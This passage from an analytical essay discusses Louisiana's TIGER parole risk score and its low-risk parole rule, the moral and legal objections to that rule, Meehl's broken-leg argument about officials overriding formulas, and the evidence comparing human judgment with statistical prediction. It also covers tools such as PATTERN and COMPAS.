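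Unanimous voting is a more likely cause. If each of three members independently voted for release in 70 percent of cases, at least two would agree to release in 78 percent, but all three would in only 34 percent. Real panel members hear the same evidence and tend to vote alike, so the actual effect is probably smaller. The board's membership also changed, as Landry appointed five of its seven members. Two of his appointees voted for parole in only about 21 percent of their cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor appointed, did so nearly twice as often.

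The requirement of a longer period without a disciplinary offence excluded other prisoners. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, also pointed to reforms in 2017 that had widened eligibility for release. He said the board faced harder cases once many of the newly eligible people had left. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative* (2024) confirms that after those reforms the number of prisoners fell and the share held for violent offences rose. This gradual change may explain some of the decline, but it does not fit well with a sudden drop in August 2024.

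Claims in TIGER's favour need the same caution. LSU said in 2021 that its work had helped cut the prison population by almost a quarter and save more than $150 million a year. The 2017 reforms took effect during the same period, so these figures do not show how much the score contributed.

### Two prisoners with the same rating

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a parole hearing set for September 2024. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had once broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

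Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and he had twice had parole revoked. Prison staff had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. But his warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously for release. Nearly four years later, ProPublica found Allen sober and working full time as a truck driver, with no parole violations.

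Allen's success does not show that his score was wrong. Suppose a moderate rating meant a 40 percent risk of reoffending. Sixty out of 100 people with that rating would still succeed, and Allen could be one of them. If his real risk was only 10 percent, as a sympathetic board member might have thought, his chance of success was 90 percent. That is only one and a half times as high as 60 percent, so a single success is weak evidence for the lower estimate of his risk. Twenty similar cases would be more informative, since a 40 percent risk implies about eight failures and a 10 percent risk about two. Those cases would have to include everyone the board released despite the score, because reporters looking for a former prisoner to interview may well choose one who has done well.

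His case does show that the 2024 rule has a drawback. Had it applied in 2021, it would have kept in prison a man who went on to live lawfully for almost four years. Nobody can observe how Alexander would have behaved over the same period.

TIGER's creators had published evidence relevant to Alexander's age. In *Recidivism in the State of Louisiana*, Shihadeh, Nordyke and Reed (2014) studied prisoners who had served very long terms. Among those convicted of armed robbery, 7 percent of people released after age 50 returned to prison within five years, compared with 22 percent of younger people. Alexander's sentence was shorter and his crimes were different, so the 7 percent figure does not apply directly to him. But the only age among the inputs ProPublica lists is age at first arrest, which cannot reflect a decline in risk as a person gets older.

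### The moral claim

Pearl Wise, who sat on the Louisiana board from 2016 to 2023, told ProPublica that prisoners deserve an opportunity to show they have changed. Her view can be set out as an argument against the low-risk rule:

1. Parole decides whether a person regains his liberty before his sentence ends.
2. For a prisoner rated moderate or high, the rating alone rules parole out.
3. The rating depends on facts that he cannot alter.
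4. A decision about a person's liberty should not depend wholly on facts he cannot alter.
5. The rule therefore treats him unjustly.

A defender of the law could question how much the first premise matters, since a prisoner who serves a full sentence gets no more than the judge ordered. But when judges in Louisiana set sentences, they typically assumed that early release was possible. A judge who imposed 20 years on that assumption may not have meant the prisoner to serve all 20.

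The second premise is true of parole but not of every form of release. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections says that eligible prisoners can earn up to 360 days of credit for completing approved programmes. A prisoner with a moderate rating may still shorten his time in prison through effort, although by much less than parole could.

In the third premise, "cannot alter" has to mean "cannot alter now," because Alexander could have kept to his curfew. Prisoners had less control over other inputs, even at the time. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that people from poor communities have fewer chances to build a work history, and that uneven policing gives Black people more drug convictions than white people, although both groups use drugs about equally often. Alexander left school in the fourth grade to help support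 his family.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Courts punish people for acts that nobody can undo, and few would call that unfair. So a fact can be a fair basis for a decision even if nobody can change it. A supporter of the premise needs to distinguish punishing someone for what he did from detaining him for what he might do. She can then argue that in the second case the state should leave him some way to show that he will not do it.

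This claim is about fairness and does not depend on better predictions. Even if drug treatment added nothing to TIGER's accuracy, someone who thinks the state owes Alexander a way to influence his future would still want the board to hear him. There is also a practical reason to reward effort. In answers dictated to a fellow prisoner, Alexander told the reporters that people in prison had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. Evidence from Georgia suggests that prisoners respond to the prospect of parole.

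Supporters of the law can reply that past facts predict reoffending and that potential victims have claims too. A man who has broken parole twice may well do so again, however sincere he sounds at a hearing. Fixed facts can also help a prisoner whose crime would alarm a board, and a ban on static factors would exclude that evidence. In the Louisiana data, Shihadeh and colleagues found that no one released after a second-degree murder conviction returned for a new crime within five years. Hundley belonged to that group, and a score based on past outcomes supported his release.

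This reply is a good reason to give past facts weight, but not to ignore everything else. A board that hears a prisoner with a moderate rating can still refuse him, and some Louisiana board members refused all such prisoners before the law required it. To justify the bar, its defenders would have to show that boards choose badly among these prisoners, or that hearing them is not worthwhile.

Landry argued that people released early come back "again and again". According to state figures cited by Verite News, 22.2 percent of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full terms. The board chose whom to parole, so the gap may reflect its selection of lower-risk people, the benefits of supervision, or both. Refusing parole also postpones the risk more than it removes it. Alexander's sentence, for example, ends in about five years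 whatever his rating.

A hearing does not guarantee that a parole board will consider how a prisoner has changed. Critics told Verite News that members of Louisiana's board now look almost exclusively at criminal records. In August 2025 Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him, asked for parole. His mother and the assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him both supported his release. Four of the five members voted for it, but the vote had to be unanimous. The old law had the same requirement in his case, but it would have let him reapply after two years, while the new one makes him wait five.

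### A similar score with a different use

The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) is also calculated from facts that prisoners cannot change through effort (age, sex and criminal record), but its stated use is to guide supervision and places in rehabilitation programmes. A man whose CSRA rating is too high may face closer supervision or get a place in a programme he does not need, whereas in Louisiana the same error in his TIGER rating removes any chance of parole.

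Too much supervision can also do harm. Rhett Covington, a Louisiana corrections official, told LSU that it takes low-risk people away from their jobs and makes them more likely to fail. But a parole officer who sees that someone is doing well can usually reduce their supervision. The moral objection to static factors is weaker when a score guides services, because the person can still influence what happens next.

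### The objection to retroactive punishment

Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica of a separate objection. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Starr argues that the opportunity for parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, so a new rule that removes it appears to increase the punishment retroactively. This objection would apply even if TIGER used only dynamic factors, although a prisoner who cannot improve his score is more certain to lose that opportunity.

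The state can answer that Alexander lost only a possibility of parole, since the board was always free to refuse it. That does not settle the objection, because in *Garner v. Jones* (2000) the US Supreme Court asked whether a retroactive parole rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. A Louisiana prisoner would have to show that he had a real chance of parole under the old rules. Allen's release helps show this, because the board sometimes paroled people with moderate ratings, but figures on how often it did so would be much stronger evidence.

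In a related case, *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections*, the Louisiana Supreme Court considered a prisoner's challenge to the loss of good-time credits that he could have earned under the law in force when he committed his crimes. Parole is harder to protect on this ground because it depends on a board's discretion.

At first, even specialists did not expect the 2024 laws to affect people already eligible for parole. The Parole Project, the re-entry organisation that Hundley directs, told readers in *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) that those people's eligibility would not change. Alexander's letter arrived that summer. No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk requirement since then.

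The legislature has kept that requirement while changing the rules around it. *Louisiana House Bill HB208* (2025) proposed extending the 36-month disciplinary rule to several special routes to parole, including those for older prisoners and people sentenced as juveniles, and the legislature enacted that change. In 2026 it eased the rules slightly. *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off* (Bell, 2026) reports on a law that rewards prisoners who earn an associate's degree. The reward is 90 days off the sentence, according to ProPublica's *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, and corrections officials asked a legislator to sponsor the bill. Alexander cannot read or write, so he is unlikely to benefit.

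## The broken-leg argument for letting a human overrule a formula

Louisiana's parole board could not consider Calvin Alexander's near-blindness or his wheelchair, because his rating had already ruled out parole. Many people would say a board should be free to act on facts like these. The best-known example supporting that view comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career arguing that formulas predict at least as well as professionals do.

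### Meehl's example

Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts and makes a judgment. In statistical or actuarial prediction, a fixed rule combines them, as in Burgess's count of favourable facts. Grove and Meehl (1996) retell an example from the book in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday. The sociologist then learns that X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to keep expecting him at the cinema.

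Grove and Meehl argue that facts too rare for the formula to include are still important, because a wrong forecast matters to the person it concerns and because many different rare facts can together affect a large group. For example, forty facts that each apply to one prisoner in 2,000 would together apply to about one in 50.

### Five premises and four prisoners

The hip cast supports a general power to override scores only if five things are true:

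1. A relevant fact lies outside the formula.
2. The official can see it.
3. She recognises that it matters, and in which direction.
4. It matters enough to move the person across the threshold for the decision.
5. She does not also see many exceptions where there are none.

The fifth premise is about all the cases she decides, including the many in which nothing unusual has happened.

Professor X's cast easily meets the first four conditions, and few people would wrongly think they had seen a hip cast. Parole cases are harder. A hypothetical board releases people only if their risk of reoffending is below 30 percent. It hears four prisoners and has private information about each. One has had a stroke, one has completed a drug treatment course, one has threatened his former wife in a letter from prison, and one weeps at the hearing and says he is sorry. The score puts the man who wrote the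 letter at 20 percent and the other three at 40 percent.

The stroke is the closest to a broken leg. It has paralysed the man's right side, and a hospital report confirms it. The third premise is still in doubt because paralysis, like Martin Hale's lung disease, makes some crimes much harder but leaves others possible, such as selling drugs. Some strokes also damage self-control. The same doubt applies to Alexander, who was in prison on drug charges.

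The fourth premise tends to be false for the treatment course. A certificate proves that the prisoner finished the course, but it is weaker evidence that he has stopped using drugs. Even if the treatment works, completing it may barely change his forecast if, as in Hale's case, most people with the same score have completed it too.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a similar case in graduate psychology admissions at the University of Oregon. The department planned to reject everyone below a cut-off based on grades and test scores. To test the plan, Dawes told his colleagues that the cut-off was in force but secretly passed on any low scorer who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission, because for each one there was a higher scorer with a comparable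 strength. The parallel with parole is imperfect, since a university has limited places and a parole board can release everyone who is safe enough.

The board will know about the threat only if prison staff read the letter or the woman reports it. The threat clearly counts against the prisoner, but the examiner has no table showing how often people carry out such threats. Suppose this one raises his overall risk from 20 to 25 percent, which is still under the board's limit. The limit is a poor guide here because it treats all reoffending alike, and the crime she fears is much worse than the average offence behind the original 20 percent.

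Remorse is the weakest of the four. A prisoner who wants to go home has a reason to appear remorseful whether or not he is. Apparent remorse would also have to be a fairly strong sign of lower risk to change the decision. Suppose 60 in 100 of the people who would not reoffend appear remorseful at a hearing. By Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability with new evidence, apparent remorse lowers a 40 percent risk of reoffending to below 30 percent only if fewer than 39 in 100 of those who would reoffend also appear remorseful. An examiner is unlikely to know either figure.

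### How professionals have compared with formulas

These cases show where an override might go wrong, but not how often officials make such mistakes. Psychologists have a large body of evidence on the related question of whether professionals or formulas predict better overall.

Meehl's 1954 review found 16 to 20 comparisons of formulas with professionals, depending on which studies one counts. According to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the professional or better in all but one. The three main outcomes in these studies were reoffending, success in education or training, and recovery from severe mental illness. Meehl was cautious about generalising, noting that researchers had often said little about the professionals' skill and that some had tested a formula on the same people whose data they had used to build it.

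Later evidence made Meehl more confident. Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to parole violations. The researchers counted a study as a tie unless one method had a lead comparable to 60 percent correct against 50 percent.

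| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Professional clearly more accurate | 8 |

The eight studies in which professionals outperformed the formula had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little or no difference to how well professionals did against it.

Two of the comparisons involved parole. In Burgess's study, prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do. When two of them predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Burgess's count of favourable facts. But when they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases unclassified, which should have made their task easier. Burgess tested his count on the men he had studied, but Grove and Meehl think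 this gave it little advantage because he had not fitted any weights to the data.

The second comes from Pennsylvania, where John Carroll and colleagues followed people who had parole interviews between October 1977 and May 1978. Dawes and colleagues describe the results. The board made final decisions in 743 cases, granted parole in about 85 percent of them, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. Within a year, about a quarter of those released had failed, for example by absconding, breaking parole conditions or committing a crime.

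The interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting who would fail. The highest correlation between any rating and any of these outcomes was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. That is also weak, but the interviewers had the same three facts and did worse. They did better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among people convicted of new offences, the ratings of assaultive potential had a correlation of 0.27 with seriousness, but past heroin use alone had a correlation of 0.45.

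The researchers could follow only the people the board released, so the interviewers may have shown their skill mainly in choosing whom to refuse. Dawes and colleagues reply that no data support this explanation, and that critics would need a new one for every other study in which formulas predicted better than people. They dismiss it a little too quickly in the case of parole, because the interviewers probably did recommend refusal for many of the people they rated worst. Still, about 630 people were released, and good ratings should have separated the better risks from the worse ones among them.

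The study is better evidence about whether interviewers can judge risk from impressions such as remorse than about whether they can spot rare facts such as a stroke. An interviewer forms an impression of everyone she meets, so if such impressions were a good guide to risk, her ratings should have predicted failure. But a rare fact barely affects a correlation. Suppose 2 percent of those released had a condition that made failure impossible, and an interviewer identified all of them but could not tell anyone else apart. Her ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with the outcome. So a correlation of 0.06 does not rule out skill at spotting the few prisoners who are like Professor X.

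### The case against overrides

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl objected that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Grove and Meehl derive a similar conclusion from the comparison studies. Suppose an official and a formula each predict whether a person will reoffend, yes or no. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. In each of those cases exactly one of them is right. If they disagree in d cases and the official is right in r of them, then

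official's correct predictions − formula's correct predictions = r − (d − r) = 2r − d.

Officials are more accurate than the formula overall only if more than half of their departures from it are right. Since the studies show that professionals are rarely more accurate than formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that their departures tend to be wrong.

This conclusion follows for the 64 studies in which the formula clearly won, but it is too strong for the 64 ties. Suppose an official disagrees with a formula in 30 cases out of 100 and is right in 18 of them. She gets six more cases right than the formula, a lead small enough for the meta-analysis to count as a tie, even though 60 percent of her departures were correct. The result would also be a tie if she were right in only 12 of the 30, so a tie does not show whether most of her departures were correct.

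Most of these studies also compared two separate forecasts, whereas a parole examiner sees the score before she decides whether to depart from it. A few researchers have tested something closer to her position. In a study by Melton, described in Meehl's book, 14 counsellors interviewed 543 new students and predicted their college grades. When the counsellors knew the formula's prediction, their forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the difference was borderline statistically significant. Weaker counsellors did predict as well as the good ones once they could use the formula.

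Dawes and colleagues cite two similar experiments. In 1968 Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality test results, and their judgments were less valid than the rule. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen later asked people to pick winners of a baseball award, and told them that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and on average neither group reached 14. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement has been tested in only a few settings. None of the three experiments involved a parole board, and a counsellor or baseball fan has little to lose by ignoring a formula.

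Another study separates the second premise, seeing a fact, from the third, knowing what to do with it. Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to rate tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and to give an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' nine separate ratings did predict survival, though modestly. The pathologists had seen useful information but had not combined it well. A parole examiner could likewise notice that a prisoner has lost touch with his old friends and give that far too much or far too little weight.

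### When overriding pays

Even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh good judgment about exceptions when true exceptions are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official decides 1,000 cases, and in 2 percent of them a fact outside the score, correctly weighed, would put the person on the other side of the board's limit. She spots 80 percent of these exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in 5 percent of the other cases. The 5 percent rate is not an especially harsh assumption, since it means she correctly follows the score in 95 of every 100 ordinary cases. She would still overrule the score wrongly 49 times and correctly only 16 times.

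| | She overrides | She follows the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True exceptions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of her 65 overrides are right, or about a quarter. If she had always followed the score, she would have missed all 20 exceptions. With her overrides, she misses only four of them but wrongly overrules the score in 49 other cases.

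Even if she spotted all 20 true exceptions, her wrong overrides would still outnumber the right ones by more than two to one. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, she would make about 10 wrong overrides and still get 16 right. The balance also depends on how common true exceptions are. With her original error rates, she would make as many right overrides as wrong ones if true exceptions made up about 6 percent of cases.

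Counting errors like this assumes that a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good. To drop that assumption, let B be the benefit of a right override and C the cost of a wrong one. Let e be the share of cases that are true exceptions, s the share of those she spots, and f the share of other cases she wrongly flags. Her overrides do more good than harm if

e × s × B > (1 − e) × f × C.

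Rearranging gives

B / C > (1 − e) × f / (e × s).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 49/16, or about 3.1, so her overrides are worthwhile only if the good from a right one is more than about three times the harm from a wrong one.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If q is the probability that the case really is an exception, she should override when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means when

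q > C / (B + C).

If B and C are equal, she needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If B is three times C, 25 percent is enough.

### High stakes

A rare fact may be worth acting on because so much depends on it. In the case of the threatening letter, a correct override might save a woman's life, while a mistaken one keeps in prison a man who would have left her alone. If the board thinks the first outcome matters 99 times as much as the second, then under the rule, the board should hold him if the chance that the threat is a true exception is more than 1 percent.

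This is a serious reply to anyone who judges overrides only by how many are right. It would also justify more than most people would accept. An official who reasons this way could hold almost any violent offender on a vague suspicion, and she would be wrong nearly every time. Holding 99 harmless people for an extra year to stop one dangerous man takes 99 years of liberty from them in total, and the board has to be willing to defend that trade-off openly. It also has to compare holding the man with other ways of protecting his former wife, such as a condition that he stay away from her. If a condition would remove most of the danger, keeping him in prison adds much less benefit.

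The stakes are different when an official overrides a score in the prisoner's favour. If the man with the stroke is an exception, release spares him years in prison that protect nobody. If he isn't, the board has released someone whose risk is above its limit and who may commit a crime. A board that would release him on modest evidence could reasonably demand more before releasing a man with a history of killing.

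### Extra information and obvious exceptions

Defenders of human judgment sometimes object that studies comparing people with formulas were unfair because the people had no more information than the formula. For a fair comparison, Meehl required both sides to use the same data, since he wanted to know which method combined facts better. A study that follows this rule cannot test whether an official benefits from knowing something the formula omits.

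But Grove and Meehl report that in most of the studies in the meta-analysis the professional had all the formula's information and more, and that the formula never had more than the professional. The reply therefore applies to only a minority of the studies. Dawes and colleagues treat the parole interviewers' failure as particularly telling because the interviewers had this advantage.

The broken-leg argument can be repaired by looking at what the extra information was. In the studies that Grove and Meehl describe in detail, it was usually interview notes, personality tests or a questionnaire about hobbies, which researchers or staff had collected for everyone. Such information may add little to a good formula, whereas a hip cast adds a great deal in the very few cases where there is one. Studies that give professionals an interview with every person therefore provide little evidence about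 how well professionals use rare, decisive facts.

Medicine has some exceptions to the usual result. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, so he may have noticed valid signs that the system did not use. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted better than doctors did. Because the specialist had more facts than APACHE-II, the 1989 study does not clearly show that he was better at combining them. This does not weaken the case for overrides, which rests on the claim that a human may know things the formula leaves out.

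A second reply concerns how obvious an exception is, and on this Grove and Meehl agree with much of what defenders of overrides say. They point out that the broken-leg example relies on two near certainties: anyone can check that Professor X is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast cannot walk to the cinema. They think that parole boards usually lack both. A board that relies on a prisoner's changed attitude is unsure whether his attitude has changed and how much such a change would lower his risk.

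This rules out the remorse case and probably the treatment case, but it leaves room for the stroke. Grove and Meehl go further and suggest that a professional's good overrides may be hidden among bad ones. Many disagreements with a formula do not involve any special fact. The professional has simply given the same facts different weights, and applied those weights inconsistently. The official's 65 overrides could be a mixture of this kind:

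| Reason for the override | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A documented, unusual fact such as a paralysing stroke | 9 | 1 |
| A different view of the criminal record, or an impression from the hearing | 7 | 48 |
| All overrides | 16 | 49 |

Her overall record is poor, but in the first row, a ban on every override would lose nine good decisions to avoid one bad one. Grove and Meehl suggested that, if research confirmed this pattern, professionals should be taught that the formula usually predicts better and that they should depart from it only for clear-cut broken legs. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

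A broader worry is that experiments may not resemble professional work at all. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a researcher's online notebook with updates to 2025, compares the record of formulas with separate research in which people judge well by simple rules of thumb under natural conditions. It considers several ways to reconcile the two but does not settle on one. The worry applies less to the Pennsylvania study, where the interviewers were doing their ordinary jobs and their recommendations decided almost every case.

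### Which premises need evidence

The first premise is partly a matter of logic, since any short list of inputs omits something, but only data can show whether a particular omission, such as remorse, is related to reoffending. The second premise depends largely on procedure. An agency can check whether its examiners receive medical reports and copies of threatening letters, and can change its rules if they don't.

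The third premise is empirical, and Einhorn's pathologists are a reason not to assume it. In the fourth, how far a stroke lowers the risk of robbery is a factual question, but the board's limit of 30 percent, like any threshold, is a value judgment. B and C are also value judgments, so no study of reoffending can settle them.

The fifth premise depends on evidence about the officials concerned, because a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and one of 1 percent lead to opposite conclusions when the two errors count equally. That evidence is slow to collect for the overrides that are easiest to defend, which are those based on documented, unusual facts. If officials made ten such overrides per 1,000 cases, as in the mixture above, Pennsylvania's 743 decisions would have included seven or eight, too few to tell whether they are right 90 percent of the time or only 70 percent.

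## Whether better inputs would solve the problem

An agency that knows its score omits something important could add the missing fact to the score instead of relying on examiners to account for it. Every prisoner the fact applies to would then benefit, including those whose examiner was tired or had not read the file. This works best for facts that are common and easy to record, such as drug treatment. A paralysing stroke is too rare for the agency to work out from past cases how many points it should be worth.

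### Tools built to register change

Many of the broader tools follow the risk-need-responsivity model, which the psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and Robert Hoge set out in 1990. Its three rules for rehabilitation are that staff should give the most intensive help to the people at highest risk, aim that help at needs connected with crime, such as addiction, and deliver it in a form the person can respond to. A man who cannot read, for example, should not be given a course built around a workbook. A criminal record can show who is at high risk, but it is little help in deciding what to work on, so the model also requires dynamic factors.

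The LSI-R came out of this approach. It has 54 items, and most add a point to the score if the answer counts against the person. Ten items concern the criminal record. Someone who finds a steady job and drops his old friends can lower his score by several points on the other items, but the points for his record remain.

The federal prison system has a newer tool, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. There are separate versions for men and women, and each has one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. NACDL's *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, published by an association of American defence lawyers, set out the points. On the men's general scale, where a higher total means a higher risk, they are:

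| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Age at assessment | 0 (over 60) | 35 (under 26) |
| Criminal history | 0 | 40 |
| Current violent or sexual offence, past violence, escapes | 0 | 23 |
| Misconduct in prison | 0 | 9 |
| Refusal to pay restitution or support dependants | 0 | 2 |
| Education | −2 | 0 |
| Drug treatment | −6 | 0 |
| Other programmes completed | −12 | 0 |
| Vocational courses and prison industry work | −2 | 0 |
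| Total | −22 | 109 |

Men who never had a drug problem get −6 points for drug treatment. A man who completes residential treatment gets −4, so even after recovering he scores 2 points higher on this item than they do. He can take at most 20 points off his total score by completing courses and treatment, and he can avoid up to 11 points by keeping the rules and making his payments.

Martin Hale's Salient Factor Score stayed at 4 whatever he did in prison. If PATTERN applied to him, his score would change a lot. Suppose his record gives him six criminal history points under the federal sentencing rules, and he gets no points for earlier violence or escapes. Staff assess him on arrival at age 24 and again at age 28. By then he has completed residential drug treatment, a vocational course and four other programmes, and has earned a high school equivalency certificate.

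| | Aged 24 | Aged 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 28 |
| Violent offence | 5 | 5 |
| Criminal history | 16 | 16 |
| Drug treatment | 0 | −4 |
| Education | 0 | −2 |
| Four other programmes | 0 | −9 |
| Vocational course | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 56 | 33 |

A total of 55 or more is high risk, 40 to 54 is medium and 6 to 39 is low. Ageing alone would have taken Hale from high to medium, and his own efforts take him to low. His rating on the violence scale also falls from high to low, which matters because the worse of the two ratings counts. His lung disease doesn't affect his rating on either scale.

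Effort does less to lower the rating of a man with a longer record. A violent offender under 26 in the worst criminal history category gets 80 points on the general scale for those three facts alone, before any deductions. Even if he completes every program offered, he cannot reach a low rating until he turns 41.

The rating affects how soon a prisoner leaves. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), prisoners with eligible offences earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes, and those who keep a minimum or low rating earn five more. In *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland explained that the credits go towards time in pre-release custody or on supervised release, and apply only if the prisoner's rating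 is minimum or low. A medium rating can therefore keep a federal prisoner in prison much longer, as it does in Louisiana, but in the federal system he has some means of changing it. Staff are supposed to rescore him at his regular programme reviews, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Eligibility/Risk Assessment Training*.

RisCanvi, the Catalan tool, has 20 static inputs and 23 dynamic ones, such as level of education. It uses logistic regression to estimate how likely someone is to return to prison on a new sentence within five years, and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff use the result in evaluations that inform parole, the conditions of a sentence and rehabilitation plans.

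RisCanvi has no fixed reduction for progress like PATTERN's 12 points. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* reports that progress in rehabilitation is not guaranteed to lower a prisoner's score. The tool has 23 dynamic inputs, but regression gives each one whatever weight fits the past cases. If prisons had mostly sent their most troubled people to a certain course, completing it could be associated with more reoffending, and a fitted formula would then add points for it. The study's replacement models prevent this by not allowing any weight to have the wrong sign.

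Scores also have to be updated. Catalan prisoners are supposed to get a new evaluation every six months, but most have longer gaps in their records, and complete evaluations are reliably available only near the end of a sentence. If a prisoner changes early in the sentence, the score may not reflect it for years.

### What rescoring adds to prediction

Recording a dynamic factor once may add less to a risk score than measuring how it changes. A note on arrival in prison that a man uses heroin may add little, because people with addictions often have long criminal records that already count against them. A note four years later that he has stopped adds information that his criminal record doesn't contain.

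The best numbers on this come from a review of PATTERN published by the National Institute of Justice, which covered 40,293 people who left federal prisons between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers used stored data to calculate what each person's score would have been at the first and last assessments, then checked who was rearrested or returned to federal custody. For men on the general scale, the AUC over three years was 0.739 with the first score and 0.775 with the last. The last score therefore correctly ranked about four more of every 100 pairs made up of one man who was rearrested or returned to custody and one who was not.

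That is a real but modest improvement. PATTERN does well by the standards of the field. A 2012 meta-analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found an average AUC of 0.66 for general offending across nine tools. But those studies covered other populations, so the difference may not be due to PATTERN's inputs.

Some of the change in PATTERN scores comes from ageing. Men with at least two assessments lost an average of 7.5 points on the general scale, of which 2.4 came from the age item. On the violence scale, age accounted for almost half the fall. Updating age requires no interview or record of courses taken, so a fairer test of the conduct items would compare the PATTERN score at release with a score based only on criminal record and current age.

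The reviewers also compared men by how their risk level had moved:

| Risk level at last assessment | Share of men | Reoffended within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than at first | 30.5% | 35.5% |
| The same | 66.5% | 47.4% |
| Higher | 3.0% | 64.8% |

These groups started at different risk levels (a man already at minimum risk cannot move down), so the table alone is weak evidence. The reviewers' regression is more useful because it compares men with the same first score. Each one-point increase between the first and last assessment was associated with about 6 percent higher odds of reoffending. If a man whose score had not changed had a 47 percent risk, a man with the same first score whose score had fallen by 7.5 points would have a risk of about 36 percent. A difference that large could easily change a parole decision.

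This evidence doesn't show that the courses made anyone less likely to reoffend, because the men who signed up may have already been determined to stay out of prison. Course completion can still help predict who will reoffend, even if the courses changed no one. But once completing a course improves a man's score, men will take courses for that reason, and completion may become a less reliable sign of low risk.

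### When two facts did as well as COMPAS

The best-known evidence that a longer list of inputs may add nothing comes from *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each defendant's sex, age, current charge and a summary of their criminal record. They then recruited 400 people online, with no special expertise, to read 50 descriptions each and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The majority answer for each defendant was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the COMPAS risk score.

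A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was correct about 67 percent of the time on defendants whose records were not used to fit it. Many readers took this to mean that the more than one hundred other items in COMPAS's 137-item questionnaire were worthless. The company that sells COMPAS replied that its recidivism score uses only six inputs, and that most of the questionnaire assesses needs. If so, the comparison was between two inputs and six, and it is weaker evidence about the value of adding inputs than it first seemed.

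Age and past convictions carry much of the information that other recorded facts would supply, since people with long records are also more likely to have lost jobs and used drugs. Anyone who proposes a longer list of inputs should have to show that it predicts better than those two alone.

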